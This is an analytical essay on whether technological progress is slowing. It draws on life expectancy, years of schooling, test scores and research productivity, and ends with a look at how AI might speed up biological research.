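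Drugs and medical care account for 48% of the gain, but that total leaves out some technology. "Public health" here includes safer cars, which are certainly technology, and the discovery that babies are safer sleeping on their backs, which is new knowledge but needs no equipment. Technology caused about half of the gain if the term covers only medical products and procedures, and well over half if it covers what people know how to do.

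### Invention and spread

Even where technology did cause a gain, the invention may have been old. Imagine ten countries of equal size and a single invention that adds ten years to life expectancy wherever people adopt it. One country adopts it in the first decade, two in the second, four in the third, two in the fourth and the last one in the fifth. World life expectancy then rises by 1, 2, 4, 2 and 1 years in successive decades. Technological progress seems to speed up and then slow down, although the only invention came at the start.

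The germ theory set off a fall in infectious disease that began in Western Europe in the late nineteenth century and spread to most of the world only from the 1920s. Prados de la Escosura finds that inequality in life expectancy between countries rose until the mid-1920s, while only a few rich countries used the new methods. Inequality then fell until the early 1980s, as poorer countries adopted these methods. World life expectancy rose fastest while inequality was falling, so those decades are better evidence of rapid spread than of rapid invention.

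Inequality in life expectancy has partly widened again since 1990. Prados de la Escosura links this to the AIDS epidemic, the collapse of communism, and new treatments for heart and lung disease that poor countries can't easily afford. So the world's average life expectancy can grow more slowly even while invention is rapid.

The spread of existing knowledge matters within rich countries too. Statins, which lower cholesterol, became available in the late 1980s but came into wide use in the 1990s. Advice to smoke less and wear seat belts was familiar before 1990. The clearest examples of new knowledge in Buxbaum and colleagues' figures are the HIV drugs of the mid-1990s and the advice on babies' sleep, which together account for about 0.3 of the 3.3 years gained. Inventions made after 1990 must have contributed more than that, because some heart and cancer treatments were also new, but most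 of the gain probably came from wider use of what doctors already knew.

### Technologies that shortened lives

Some technologies kill people. Coal heated homes and powered factories, and its smoke damaged the lungs of people living nearby. In December 1952, a few days of smog in London killed about 4,000 people by the official count, and later estimates run as high as 12,000. Nineteenth-century Chicago piped its sewage into Lake Michigan, its source of drinking water, and then had to dig tunnels miles out under the lake to reach cleaner water.

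Cigarettes did more damage over a longer period. Machines made them cheap from the 1880s, but the deaths came decades later, so smoking held back life expectancy while medicine was improving. Quitting raised it again. American smoking rates have halved since 1964, and the fall in lung cancer accounts for about a third of a year of the gain since 1990. Most of that third of a year made up for earlier losses from smoking. The toll is still growing in most low-income countries, according to *Global divergence in critical income for adult and childhood survival*.

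Safer cars likewise added to life expectancy after 1990, but only because cars had been killing people. The 0.32 years lost to overdoses and poisoning almost cancelled the gain from fewer strokes. Life expectancy measures the net effect of these gains and losses, so it can understate how much useful technology people gained in one period and overstate it in the next.

### Is life expectancy a good proxy for technology?

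*Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?* (Cowen and Southwood, 2019) lists life expectancy among the more direct measures of scientific progress, along with crop yields and the density of computer chips. The economics writer Noah Smith disagrees, arguing in Noahpinion's *Answering the Techno-Pessimists (complete)* that life expectancy is a poor proxy for technology in general.

Smith notes that living standards in England have risen about 30-fold since the Middle Ages, while life expectancy has only doubled. This comparison is a weak argument because life expectancy has a ceiling and living standards do not. Child death rates have changed far more than life expectancy. In 1800, about 43 of every 100 children worldwide died before the age of five. In Japan or Norway today, fewer than 1 in 200 do, a fall of more than 80-fold.

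He has better support for saying that the fall in infant deaths could happen only once, so a resulting slowdown in life expectancy gains doesn't mean that medicine has stopped improving.

Smith also argues that the timing is wrong, because life expectancy for American men who had reached adulthood began to rise quickly around 1970, just as productivity growth slowed. The world record fits his case too, since health improved rapidly between 1914 and 1950 while incomes grew slowly. But productivity may be the faulty measure. Smith also lists reasons why it can slow even when technology doesn't, including an ageing workforce and a shift from goods to services. If so, a mismatch between life expectancy and productivity can't show which of them fails to track technology.

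He also argued that life expectancy had stalled almost only in the United States, although other rich countries have much the same medicine. Gains also slowed across most of Western Europe after 2011, according to data published since then, which weakens his claim that the stall was almost only American. But gains slowed sharply in England while Norway progressed steadily, which supports his point that countries with much the same medicine can have different trends in life expectancy.

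Smith is therefore right about technology in general. A cheaper solar panel or a faster chip may not lower death rates for decades, if ever. Life expectancy in the leading countries is a better guide to progress in medicine, though it lags behind that progress and also reflects habits such as smoking. Death rates from a single disease can be a much more precise guide. American deaths from HIV peaked in 1994–95, and 71% of the fall between then and 2015 came in 1996 and 1997, when combinations of new drugs first became widely available.

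## Schooling: a ceiling on years, and the question of learning

Technology affects schooling less directly than it affects death rates. The new HIV drugs saved many lives within two years, but no invention keeps teenagers in school. How long people study depends on laws, what their families can afford and the jobs open to them when they leave. Years of schooling also have a practical limit, which rich countries are beginning to approach.

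### Why years of schooling level off

Once nearly everyone finishes secondary school, average years of schooling can rise only if more people study at ages when they could be working. A nineteen-year-old student usually gives up wages, unlike a ten-year-old in a rich country, whom employers can't legally hire. Each extra year of study costs a year of pay and leaves one less working year to earn it back.

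If everyone completes 12 years of school and a share p goes on to take a four-year degree, the average is 12 + 4p years. That is 13 years if a quarter of people take a degree, 14 if half do and 16 if everyone does. An average above 16 would require mass postgraduate study. A country where most children never enter a classroom can raise its average much more, by about six years in one generation, if it opens primary schools everywhere.

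Long-run data from the United States show this levelling-off. In *Extending the Race between Education and Technology*, Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020) calculate the average schooling Americans had by age 30. People born in 1876 had 7.3 years and people born in 1951 had 13.2, a gain of 0.79 years per decade of birth. The average barely changed for people born between 1951 and 1966, then rose to 14.3 for those born in 1987. The paper puts the gain since 1951 at 0.29 years per decade, but this averages fifteen flat years with a recovery. If nearly all the gain came after 1966, the recent pace was about 0.5 years per decade, or two-thirds of the earlier pace.

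The old pace would have become hard to sustain anyway. At 0.79 years a decade, Americans born in 2051 would average 21 years of schooling, so those who started at six would leave at about 27. But schooling had not reached its ceiling when it stopped rising, since Americans born later averaged more years. According to the Center for Global Development, roughly 85% of young Americans finish high school and about a third graduate from four-year colleges, which leaves room for growth at both levels. Immigration can't explain the pause, because the series covers only people born in the United States.

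Average schooling among all adults lags behind these changes. In *Educational attainment in the world, 1950–2010*, Barro and Lee (2010) estimate that people aged 15 and over in high-income countries averaged 6.2 years of schooling in 1950 and 11.0 in 2010, a gain of 0.8 years a decade. Growth already looks slower among young adults. OECD figures show that almost half of 25- to 34-year-olds in its member countries had a university-level qualification in 2024, up from about a quarter in 2000. By the formula above, this increase adds about 0.4 years of schooling a decade, though some of these countries also had room to expand secondary schooling.

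### Children still out of school

The world as a whole is much further from the limit. Between 2000 and 2024, the share of young people completing primary school rose from 77% to 88%, according to the Global Education Monitoring Report's *Countdown to 2030* (UNESCO, 2026). The share rose from 60% to 78% for lower secondary and from 37% to 61% for upper secondary.

UNESCO projects that upper secondary completion will reach 95% only in 2105 "at current rates". But the recent pace of one percentage point a year would get there in 2058, and even an S-curve through the figures for 2000 and 2024 would do so around 2085. The projection must therefore assume a considerable slowdown, perhaps because a growing share of the world's children live in countries where few finish school.

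According to UNESCO's latest count, 273 million children and young people, about one in six, were out of school in 2024. The number fell by 127 million between 2000 and 2015 and has since risen by 9 million. That rise is small compared with the uncertainty in the count. UNESCO's *The out-of-school population is higher than previously thought* (2025) raised the previous estimate by 21 million, and the latest count still misses at least 13 million children in countries at war. However, a revision of that size would not hide another fall as large as the one before 2015.

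Population growth explains part of the stall. The share of school-age children and young people who were out of school fell from 27.2% in 2000 to 17.4% in 2015 and 16.8% in 2024, according to the United Nations' *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026). The share completing school kept rising because fewer pupils now repeat grades, so more of those who enrol finish.

### The race between education and technology

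If new technology makes educated workers more useful, the growth of schooling might be an indirect sign of technological progress. The economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz describe a race in which technology raises the demand for educated workers while schools and colleges raise the supply. When supply grows faster, the pay gap between educated and other workers shrinks. When demand grows faster, it widens. In their model,

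ln(w_S / w_U) = [D − ln(L_S / L_U)] / σ

where w_S and w_U are the wages of college-educated and other workers, L_S and L_U are their numbers, and D is the strength of demand for the college-educated. The last term, σ, measures how easily employers can replace one group with the other. Autor and colleagues estimate it at about 1.62 for the United States, so a 10% rise in the relative number of college workers lowers their relative pay by about 6%.

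Nobody can observe D directly, but rearranging the formula gives its growth. The table shows changes in logarithms per decade, where 0.10 is growth of roughly 10%. The last row follows from the other two.

| Change per decade | 1939–1979 | 1979–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative number of college workers | +0.310 | +0.213 |
| Relative pay of college workers | −0.022 | +0.072 |
| Implied demand for college workers | +0.274 | +0.330 |

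Demand grew about a fifth faster after 1979, but the slowdown in supply was the bigger change. Autor and colleagues attribute 62% of the shift in pay to supply. Katz, in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, extends the data to 2023 and puts supply's share at about three-quarters.

The growth of D is the closest thing in the schooling record to a measure of technology, and it shows only a modest acceleration. It even slowed from the early 1990s, while computers were spreading through offices, which Autor and colleagues find puzzling. However, D is a remainder, like total factor productivity, so it also captures the effects of weaker unions and a lower real minimum wage. It doesn't capture inventions that help all workers equally. Katz gives good reasons to think technology explains much of D's growth. For example, individual industries and workplaces kept hiring a larger share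 of educated workers even as those workers became more expensive.

The slower growth in the supply of graduates is partly arithmetic. In an example from Econlib (2012), the share of people with degrees starts at 1% and rises by half a percentage point a year. The ratio of graduates to non-graduates grows sixfold in the first decade but by only about a third in the fifth. Colleges could therefore expand at a steady pace and the supply of graduates could still fall behind demand.

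### Did technology or politics fill the schools?

The race between education and technology explains wages better than it explains why schooling grew. If people studied mainly to earn more, schools should have expanded soon after the pay for skilled work rose. In the United States, clerks' pay rose relative to production workers' pay from the 1820s to 1914. But high schools spread widely only from about 1910, according to Goldin and Katz (2007), in *The Race between Education and Technology*. For most of the nineteenth century, few Americans had access to a high school, however much attending one might have raised their pay.

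College attendance followed the rewards more closely. The extra pay that college graduates earned shrank in the 1970s, when many of the people born between 1951 and 1966 were deciding whether to enrol, and average schooling stood still for that group. The extra pay rose sharply after 1980, and schooling rose again among people born after 1966, who turned 18 from 1984 on. This fits the idea that young people respond to demand. However, the end of the Vietnam War draft probably contributed to the pause, because many young men had gone to college to avoid military service.

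In a rival account, the political scientist Agustina Paglayan argues that rulers built primary schools mainly to teach obedience, often after civil wars or unrest had frightened them. Prussia made school compulsory in 1763, when most Prussians worked on the land. England industrialised first but did not make school compulsory until 1880. If demand for industrial skills had filled the primary schools, England should have been ahead of Prussia.

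Recent changes don't fit either account neatly. The Global Education Monitoring Report found that, among 158 countries, the share with 12 years of compulsory education rose from 8% in 1998 to 26% in 2023, so states are still pushing schooling upwards. The report also attributes much of the long-run expansion to causes outside education policy, such as more women taking jobs, the prospect of working abroad and the end of wars. Some of these raise the rewards of schooling, but none requires new technology.

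Politics probably explains the spread of primary schools better than demand for skills does, though the reverse is true of high schools and colleges, at least in America. Since much of the world's gain in schooling came from children in poor countries getting a basic education, the world average is a weak guide to the pace of invention. Its steady rise since 1950 could reflect countries steadily adding school buildings and laws rather than steady technological progress.

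### Adjusting years for learning

Years of schooling also do not measure what pupils learn. The economists Arnold Kling and John Merrifield, quoted in National Review, criticised Goldin and Katz for not distinguishing between attending school and becoming skilled. In *Learning-Adjusted Years of Schooling (LAYS)*, Filmer, Rogers and colleagues proposed combining years of schooling and learning in one number. The World Bank's version multiplies the years of school a child can expect by the country's average test score divided by 625, which represents advanced performance.

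*Measuring human capital using global learning data* (Angrist, Djankov and colleagues, 2021) gives figures for Brazil and Ghana that show how much estimated learning can differ between countries with similar years of schooling. A Brazilian child could expect 11.7 years of school and a Ghanaian child 11.6, but the average scores were 426 and 229. Brazil therefore had 11.7 × 426/625, or 8.0, learning-adjusted years, and Ghana had 11.6 × 229/625, or 4.3.

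These estimates are shaky for poor countries. The Center for Global Development's *Does Education Need a QALY and Is LAYS It?* uses an earlier World Bank dataset that puts Ghana at about 5.5 adjusted years rather than 4.3, although time in school is nearly the same. Few poor countries take the main international tests, so researchers convert scores from regional ones, sometimes in several steps that each rely on a country that took two tests. When new results for 15-year-olds arrived, Cambodia's estimated score dropped by about 100 points, and those of Senegal and Zambia by more than 50. These drops removed 1 to 1.5 adjusted years without any change in the schools.

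The formula also treats two years of school with half the learning as equal to one year with full learning. That may be wrong, since school has benefits that tests don't measure. In Ghana, researchers found that secondary schooling improved people's lives even though it raised their test scores only a little. The formula has a different weakness in rich countries. The World Bank's *The Human Capital Index+ 2026* (2026) counts at most 12 years of school plus one of pre-school, so once a country reaches that limit, only test scores can change the result.

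### More pupils, similar scores

Angrist and colleagues built a database of test scores for 164 countries from 2000 to 2017. To see whether learning had risen with enrolment, they followed primary schooling in 72 countries between 2000 and 2015. In the Middle East and North Africa, enrolment rose from 95% to 99%, while the average score stayed around 380. Across all 72 countries, they found no significant link between changes in enrolment and changes in scores.

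Flat scores can hide progress because children outside school don't take the tests. If enrolment rises from 60% to 90% and the average score stays the same, the share of all children who reach that level of learning rises by half. The newcomers also tend to be poorer, so the average could fall even if every pupil learned as much as before. Angrist and colleagues recognise this problem but point out that scores also rose slowly in Latin America, where enrolment was already high and stable. Their data therefore show that teaching improved little, though the world's children may still have learned more than before.

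The World Bank (2026) reports that 86 of 129 low- and middle-income countries declined in nutrition, learning or workforce skills between 2010 and 2025. A country counts if any one of the three declined, so the figure doesn't show how many countries declined in learning. Recent test data are also scarce where schooling has grown most. Only 13% of countries in sub-Saharan Africa have learning data less than two years old.

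### Falling scores in rich countries

Rich countries have much better data. Since 2000 the OECD has run PISA, a test of reading, mathematics and science for 15-year-olds. Between 2018 and 2022, the average across OECD countries fell by 15 points in mathematics and 10 in reading. The 2025 round, whose results were published in September 2026, tested 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports further falls of 9 points in mathematics and about 14 in reading since 2022, while science did not change significantly. The averages in all three subjects were the lowest PISA has recorded.

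The reading score fell by 28 points between 2015 and 2025, which the OECD (2026) equates with about one and a half years of learning. This assumes that 15-year-olds gain about 20 points a year. But in its chapter on the results, the OECD warns against using a single figure, because estimates of the yearly gain range from about 10 points in Serbia to 25 in the United Kingdom. Under the learning-adjusted formula, a fall of 28 points out of 625 is a loss of only about half a year for a child with 12 years of school.

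The pandemic can't fully explain the decline in scores. Science scores peaked in 2009 and reading scores in 2012, although mathematics scores held up until 2018. Sweden did not close its schools between February and June 2020, yet its reading score fell by 21 points between 2022 and 2025. Costa Rica closed its schools for around 20 weeks and had no significant change.

Some of the decline may reflect less effort rather than less ability. Students reported trying less hard on the test than in earlier rounds. The share who rushed through simple reading questions and got them wrong rose from almost 7% in 2018 to 11% in 2025. Success rates fell most on questions with long texts. If students can read but won't concentrate, the test may understate what they know, though concentrating on a long text is a large part of reading well.

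Technology could even be contributing to the decline. Between 2022 and 2025, more students reported spending over an hour a day on social networks or video games. The OECD says this increase does not establish a direct link to falling reading scores, and it also points to disrupted classrooms and less reading for pleasure.

PISA covers only the last 25 years and tests only 15-year-olds who are in school. Most of the world's teenagers in 1900 would not have been eligible to take it. A recent fall of 28 points is therefore compatible with a very large gain in learning over the century, when most of the world learned to read.

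### Adult skills and IQ

The OECD also tested adults aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies for its 2023 Survey of Adult Skills. Compared with the previous round about a decade earlier, literacy improved significantly only in Finland and Denmark, and stagnated or declined elsewhere. Numeracy rose in eight countries and economies. Adults had more schooling than in the previous round, so longer study did not reliably raise average scores.

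Like mean years of schooling, adults' average score changes slowly when schools change. It also reflects ageing and immigration, and the latest round moved the test to tablets. The rounds are only about a decade apart, so the scores can show a recent stall but not whether adults are more skilled than their great-grandparents were.

Intelligence tests go back further. During the twentieth century, average scores rose by roughly three IQ points a decade in many countries, a trend called the Flynn effect after the researcher James Flynn. In 2015, Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek combined results from 31 countries between 1909 and 2013. They found that scores had risen about twice as fast on tests of abstract reasoning as on tests of acquired knowledge, and that the gains had become smaller in recent decades.

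The rise of three IQ points a decade probably reflects people getting better at the kind of abstract puzzle that the tests contain. Taken literally, it would mean that the average person of a century ago had an IQ of about 70 by today's standards, the usual threshold for intellectual disability, which is absurd for people who ran farms, businesses and governments. Longer schooling could explain much of the improvement. Studies of school reforms and similar changes suggest that an extra year of education raises IQ by one to five points. At the old American pace of 0.79 years a decade, schooling alone would have added between 0.8 and 4 points a decade.

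In Norway the rise has reversed. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) studied the scores of men born between 1962 and 1991 who were tested for military service. Scores rose until the cohorts born in the mid-1970s and then fell. The full rise and fall also appeared when the researchers compared brothers. This suggests that the decline did not come from immigration or from less able parents having more children, because in either case brothers born years apart should have scored about the same after adjusting for birth order.

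This is strong evidence that something in the environment changed, since brothers have the same parents, but it doesn't identify what. Possible causes include different teaching methods, less reading and a growing mismatch between old test questions and modern life. If the mismatch is the cause, young Norwegians could score worse without being any worse at the reasoning they need. The study covers only men in one country, so it can't show that the long rise in scores has ended everywhere.

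### Saturation or lost progress?

If a measure slows because it is close to its ceiling, gains should shrink most where the level is highest, and the level shouldn't fall. Literacy fits this pattern. Between 2015 and 2024, the literacy rate stayed above 95% in Europe, the Americas and eastern Asia, while in sub-Saharan Africa it rose from 64% to 69%. The world rate rose only two percentage points, to 88%, partly because many countries had little left to gain.

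A ceiling only partly explains the slower growth in years of schooling in rich countries. Secondary school is close to saturation there, but university is not. The pause in American schooling began when most young people still had no degree, and the sharp rise in the graduate wage premium after 1980 suggests that many would have gained by getting one. The slower growth since then is probably due to a mixture of saturation, cost and choice.

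The ceiling doesn't explain the trend in the number of children out of school. Since 2015 that number has risen by 29% in low-income countries, which are furthest from the ceiling, and has stayed flat in the rest of the world. The rise is a setback for schooling rather than a loss of technology.

Falling test scores are also a loss of progress. In PISA 2025, students in four Chinese provinces and cities averaged 612 points in mathematics, compared with 463 across the OECD, so the OECD average is far below any human limit. Eight countries and economies, including Türkiye, Jordan and Cambodia, improved in mathematics, reading and science between 2022 and 2025.

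The world's average years of schooling could keep rising for a long time even if schooling stops rising in the countries that have the most. The world average was 8.8 years in 2023 and has risen by about 0.7 years a decade since 1950. At that pace, it would not reach 14.3 years, the average for Americans born in 1987, until around 2100.

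## The rising research cost of each gain

Schooling is a result of technological progress and also a cause of it, because schools and universities train researchers. The number of researchers has grown much faster than life expectancy, crop yields or productivity, so each gain now takes more research than it used to. Economists disagree about whether this shows that new ideas are getting harder to find.

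### Growth per researcher

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple equation:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

The equation is true by definition, because research productivity is the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. If technology improves by 2% a year with 100,000 researchers and still by 2% with 400,000, research productivity has fallen by three-quarters. Many economic models assume that research productivity stays constant, and this assumption can be tested. If it were true, a fixed number of researchers could keep growth at 2% forever.

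Bloom and colleagues count researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers. In an example from Clancy's review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, an industry that spends $20 million when scientists earn $20,000 a year has 1,000 "effective researchers", and so does one that spends $80 million when they earn $80,000. The method includes spending on equipment and avoids counting rising wages as extra research effort.

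Across the American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth in total factor productivity (TFP) has slowed. Research productivity has therefore fallen 41-fold, or more than 5% a year. Most of this fall comes from the rise in effort, since research productivity would have fallen 23-fold even if TFP growth had held steady. In the best-known case, computer chips, density kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 this took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

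### New drugs and years of life

New drugs are the easiest output of medical research to count. The number that the US Food and Drug Administration approves each year has shown little trend since 1970, while drug companies' research effort has risen about ninefold. Bloom and colleagues found that approvals per effective researcher fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, then more than doubled by 2014, for a net fivefold fall. This measure counts a cure and a minor variant equally, so it is a poor guide to how many lives the drugs saved.

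Bloom and colleagues' other measure is years of life saved. For a given disease, it multiplies three numbers:

share of deaths caused by the disease × years lost per death × percentage fall in its death rate

For example, suppose a disease causes 20% of deaths and each victim loses 10 years of life. If its death rate falls by 3%, that saves 0.2 × 10 × 0.03 = 0.06 years of life per person, or 60 years per 1,000 people. The researchers then divided the years saved by the number of scientific papers on the disease, or by the number that reported clinical trials.

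| Disease | Period | Rise in papers | Fall in years saved per paper | Rise in trials | Fall in years saved per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold | 14.1-fold | 4.8-fold |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | 5.9-fold | 8.2-fold | 16.3-fold | 22.6-fold |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 5.1-fold | 5.3-fold | 24.2-fold | 25.3-fold |

For all cancers, papers rose 3.5-fold but years saved per paper fell only 1.2-fold, so the number of years of life saved annually must have almost tripled. That number fell by more than a quarter for breast cancer. For heart disease it hardly changed, so progress was about as fast at the end as at the start, and nearly all of the fall in research productivity came from the growing number of papers and trials.

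Research productivity for cancer as a whole rose until the mid-1980s and then declined. The years of life saved peaked around 1990 at more than 100 per 1,000 people and dropped to about 60 in the 2000s. The fall in years saved per paper looks trivial over the whole period but is much steeper when measured from 1985.

Papers and trials are rough measures of effort. For cancer, the fall in research productivity is four times as large per trial as per paper, and it isn't obvious which measure is better. Clancy reports that the number of papers per author was stable during the twentieth century and has risen only slightly since, so most of the growth in papers reflects more people doing research. The output measure has problems too. Deaths from heart disease fell partly because people smoked less, and earlier diagnosis can improve cancer survival figures without delaying any deaths. Research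 may also take decades to save lives, but if research had grown at a steady rate, this delay alone would not make productivity appear to fall, because it would affect early and late years equally.

### Constant years or constant percentages?

Bloom and colleagues define constant output as a constant percentage gain for chips, crops and the whole economy. For health they use a constant number of years, because they consider the growth of life expectancy "arithmetic", or linear. They cite the steady rise in American life expectancy at birth after 1950, at 1.8 years a decade, and Oeppen and Vaupel's straight line for the women's record. The linear description fits the second half of the twentieth century well. But American life expectancy rose about twice as fast in the first half, by 3.8 years a decade, and barely rose between 2014 and 2024.

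Measuring gains in years or as percentages makes little difference for life expectancy. As it rose from about 68 years to 79, a gain of 1.8 years a decade fell from 2.6% of the level to 2.3%, a small change compared with a fivefold rise in papers. But the choice can matter a great deal for measures that grow a lot. The table compares output per unit of research on both scales, and converting between them requires multiplying or dividing by the factor by which the level grew.

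| Measure | Period | Rise in research | Counting percentages | Counting constant amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold fall | about 165,000-fold rise |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold fall | about 29-fold fall |
| American TFP | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold fall | about 16-fold fall |
| Heart disease, per paper | 1968–2011 | 5.1-fold | about 5.9-fold fall | 5.3-fold fall |

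The conversions are approximate. The one for corn assumes yields grew by 1.5% a year, and the one for TFP uses Gordon's growth rates. For chips, whether research productivity fell depends entirely on the scale. For the other three, it fell on both scales, so even if TFP grows by constant amounts, as Philippon argues, that doesn't explain why each step takes far more research.

Jason Crawford, in *Draft for comment*, uses a sales team to show why the percentage definition can mislead. A company with five salespeople, each selling $1 million a year, doubles its sales by hiring five more. If it doubles sales again the same way the next year, its growth rate is still 100%, but the team is twice as large, so growth per salesperson has halved even though each one still sells $1 million. Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a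 more accurate title for their paper.

### Are ideas harder to find, or harder to use?

Crawford accepts that ideas get harder to find but denies that this makes stagnation inevitable, because more researchers and better tools can make up for the difficulty, as they did for chips. He also points out that if rising difficulty were the only force, progress would have been fastest in prehistory. Explaining a slowdown since the mid-twentieth century requires something that changed around then, and he suspects scientific, corporate and legal institutions. This is a good argument against treating difficulty as a complete explanation, but progress could still slow if the number of researchers stops growing.

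Other critics argue that progress comes mainly from new kinds of technology. Breeding faster horses may keep getting harder, but people invented cars instead. Bloom and colleagues' broader measures partly address this objection, since TFP covers the whole economy and years of life saved include the effects of any new kind of treatment.

Cowen and Southwood accept that research productivity has fallen but think Bloom and colleagues exaggerate the decline. They note that researchers' wages have not dropped, although one might expect them to if each researcher achieved so much less. Many people counted as researchers also spend much of their time on teaching or administration, and some of the most productive fields may be too new to compare with the past.

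The most direct challenge comes from Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, first released in 2025. They argue that Bloom and colleagues never measured ideas, only growth, which also depends on competition, regulation and much else. They linked American firms' patents to census records from 1977 to 2021 and looked for four signs that ideas were getting harder to find:

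- Patents per dollar of research should have fallen, but they rose. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* puts the increase at 50% since 1977 in the 2025 version, though the data are too noisy to be sure of any rise.
- Extra research spending should have produced fewer extra patents. Instead, a 10% increase in a firm's spending went with 2.6% more patents at the start of the period and 4.8% more by 2016.
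- Firms should have patented less over time for a given amount of research. This happened clearly in only 2 of 18 versions of the test.
- Patents should have become less closely linked to a firm's growth, but the link did not weaken.

Growth that patents don't explain did decline, especially after 2002. Asterisk attributes this to markets that no longer reward the best firms, citing evidence that less productive firms have gained market share. *The Rising Returns to R&D*, another 2025 census study, found that returns to research in American manufacturing rose sharply between 1976 and 2018. It also concluded that research now becomes obsolete faster, which could explain why high returns for individual firms don't produce faster growth overall.

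Patents are an imperfect count of ideas. Cowen and Southwood note that firms now have more ability and incentive to patent. Fort and colleagues try to allow for this by counting "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. The number of these per research dollar also rose, though Fort and colleagues concede that unpatented ideas could still be getting harder to find. Asterisk reports that the average patent's stock market value has fallen, which could mean either that markets reward good ideas less or that the ideas are less useful.

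The two sides also measure research output differently. Patents per dollar is an absolute measure, while Bloom and colleagues ask how much research it takes to raise technology by a given percentage. If patents per dollar rose by 50% while the stock of ideas doubled, the percentage that each research dollar adds to the stock would fall by a quarter. Both findings can therefore be true. The patents and the market explanation have little bearing on heart disease, where the yearly gains held steady while the number of papers rose fivefold.

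### Progress per head and total progress

Cowen and Southwood argue that many apparent slowdowns show up only when progress is measured per person. Growth in income per head has slowed in rich countries, but total world output has recently grown by 3% to 4% a year, almost certainly faster than in earlier centuries. They think total progress deserves some weight, since it reflects how many people benefit.

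In 2005 Jonathan Huebner took 7,198 advances since the Dark Ages from a published history of science and technology, divided the number in each period by world population, and concluded that innovation per head was declining. But dividing by population can hide growth in innovation. If the world goes from 100 innovations a year among one billion people to 200 among four billion, innovation per head halves even though the number of new ideas doubles. Everyone can use the same idea, so a larger population doesn't dilute it.

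The total is therefore the better guide to how fast technology is improving. Dividing by the number of researchers, rather than by population, is a better way to test whether ideas are getting harder to find, because most of the people added to the world's population never had the chance to do research. Huebner's list is also weak because its compilers could not yet know which recent inventions would matter.

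### More people and more schooling

If each gain takes more research, steady progress requires a growing supply of researchers. Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, pointed out in 1995 that the number of American scientists and engineers in research had risen from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly 1 million in 1987, without any comparable rise in economic growth. His model can be written as

growth rate of ideas = δ × H × A^(−β)

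where H is the number of researchers, A is the stock of ideas, δ is a constant and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers produces steady growth. If β is 3, roughly what the American figures imply, researchers must increase by 4.5% a year to keep technology growing by 1.5%. If their number grew by only 0.5% a year, technology growth would eventually fall below 0.2%.

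Population growth alone could not have supplied so many researchers. The share of people going into research also rose, and longer schooling prepared them for it. That share can't rise forever. At the pace of 1950 to 1987, the United States would need well over 100 million researchers by 2100, which is most of its present workforce.

Kenny (2023), in *The Ultimate Resource is Peaking*, adds education to a model of the feedback loop between population and ideas. As technology advances, inventing and using it both require more education, so schooling expands and speeds up progress. But more educated parents have fewer children, so population eventually levels off. Extra schooling also eventually adds less to invention, and progress slows but does not stop. Kenny thinks the world is approaching that stage.

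The model plausibly explains why progress sped up and might slow down, but Kenny doesn't estimate it from data, so we can't use it to date the peak. The evidence on population is stronger than the evidence on schooling, because university attendance is still rising in rich countries and adults worldwide average under nine years of school. Kenny's other reasons for a slowdown include that researchers have more to learn and need larger teams. According to the Center for Global Development, the average team behind an American patent has grown by 17% a decade.

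Kenny also argues that people increasingly want better services, while more than 70% of American corporate patents are still in manufacturing. Fort and colleagues' census data cast doubt on the patent figure, showing that manufacturers' share of patents fell from a majority in the 1970s to less than a third by the 2010s.

### Where more researchers could come from

Many people who could do research never get the chance. Kenny reports that American children from the richest 1% of families are ten times as likely to become patent holders as children from families below the median income. Fewer than 20% of American patents include a woman among the inventors. Opening research to more people could greatly increase the number of inventors, but only once. American research effort has grown by about 4.3% a year since the 1930s, and doubling the number of researchers would supply only 16 years of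 that growth.

Countries newer to research are already adding to the world's supply of scientists. Cowen and Southwood reported in 2019 that the number of scientists was growing by more than 4% a year worldwide, compared with 1.6% in North America and 1.5% in the European Union. But each gain may take more research in these newer countries too. Clancy cites a study that found falling research productivity among firms in China as well as Germany. Kenny, in *Can we sustain progress and convergence in an ageing world?*, suggests that more migration could sustain growth for another fifty years, but considers the politics a major obstacle.

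AI could loosen the limit more permanently. If it can do research in many fields, as it already does in parts of AI research, the supply of research will depend less on population and schooling and more on computing power. Bloom and colleagues count researchers by dividing research spending by wages, a method that would then need to change. If $80,000 of computing did the work of ten scientists who each earn $80,000, the method would count it as one researcher, and research productivity would seem to have risen tenfold.

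## Whether faster progress in AI will reach lives and schools

Cheaper research can lower death rates only after researchers have tested new treatments on people and millions of patients have taken them. Forecasts of what AI will do for health are bold, but most of the evidence needed to test them doesn't exist yet. Schools can adopt a chatbot much faster than hospitals can adopt a drug, so the first randomised trials in schools have already produced results.

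### A century of biology in ten years

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei predicts that powerful AI would let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic and has worked in biology. By powerful AI he means "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" that could design experiments and direct people or robots to carry them out. The 5 to 10 years start once such systems exist.

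Amodei's argument depends on a small number of discoveries, mostly tools for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He guesses that biologists make about one a year and that these drive more than half of progress in the field. He thinks a larger supply of talent could produce them roughly ten times as fast, because the same few people often make several, which suggests skill more than luck, and because many came later than they could have. Biologists had known about the bacterial defence behind CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into an editing tool. He doesn't predict a larger speedup because experiments take time however clever the experimenter is, and some discoveries have to wait for others.

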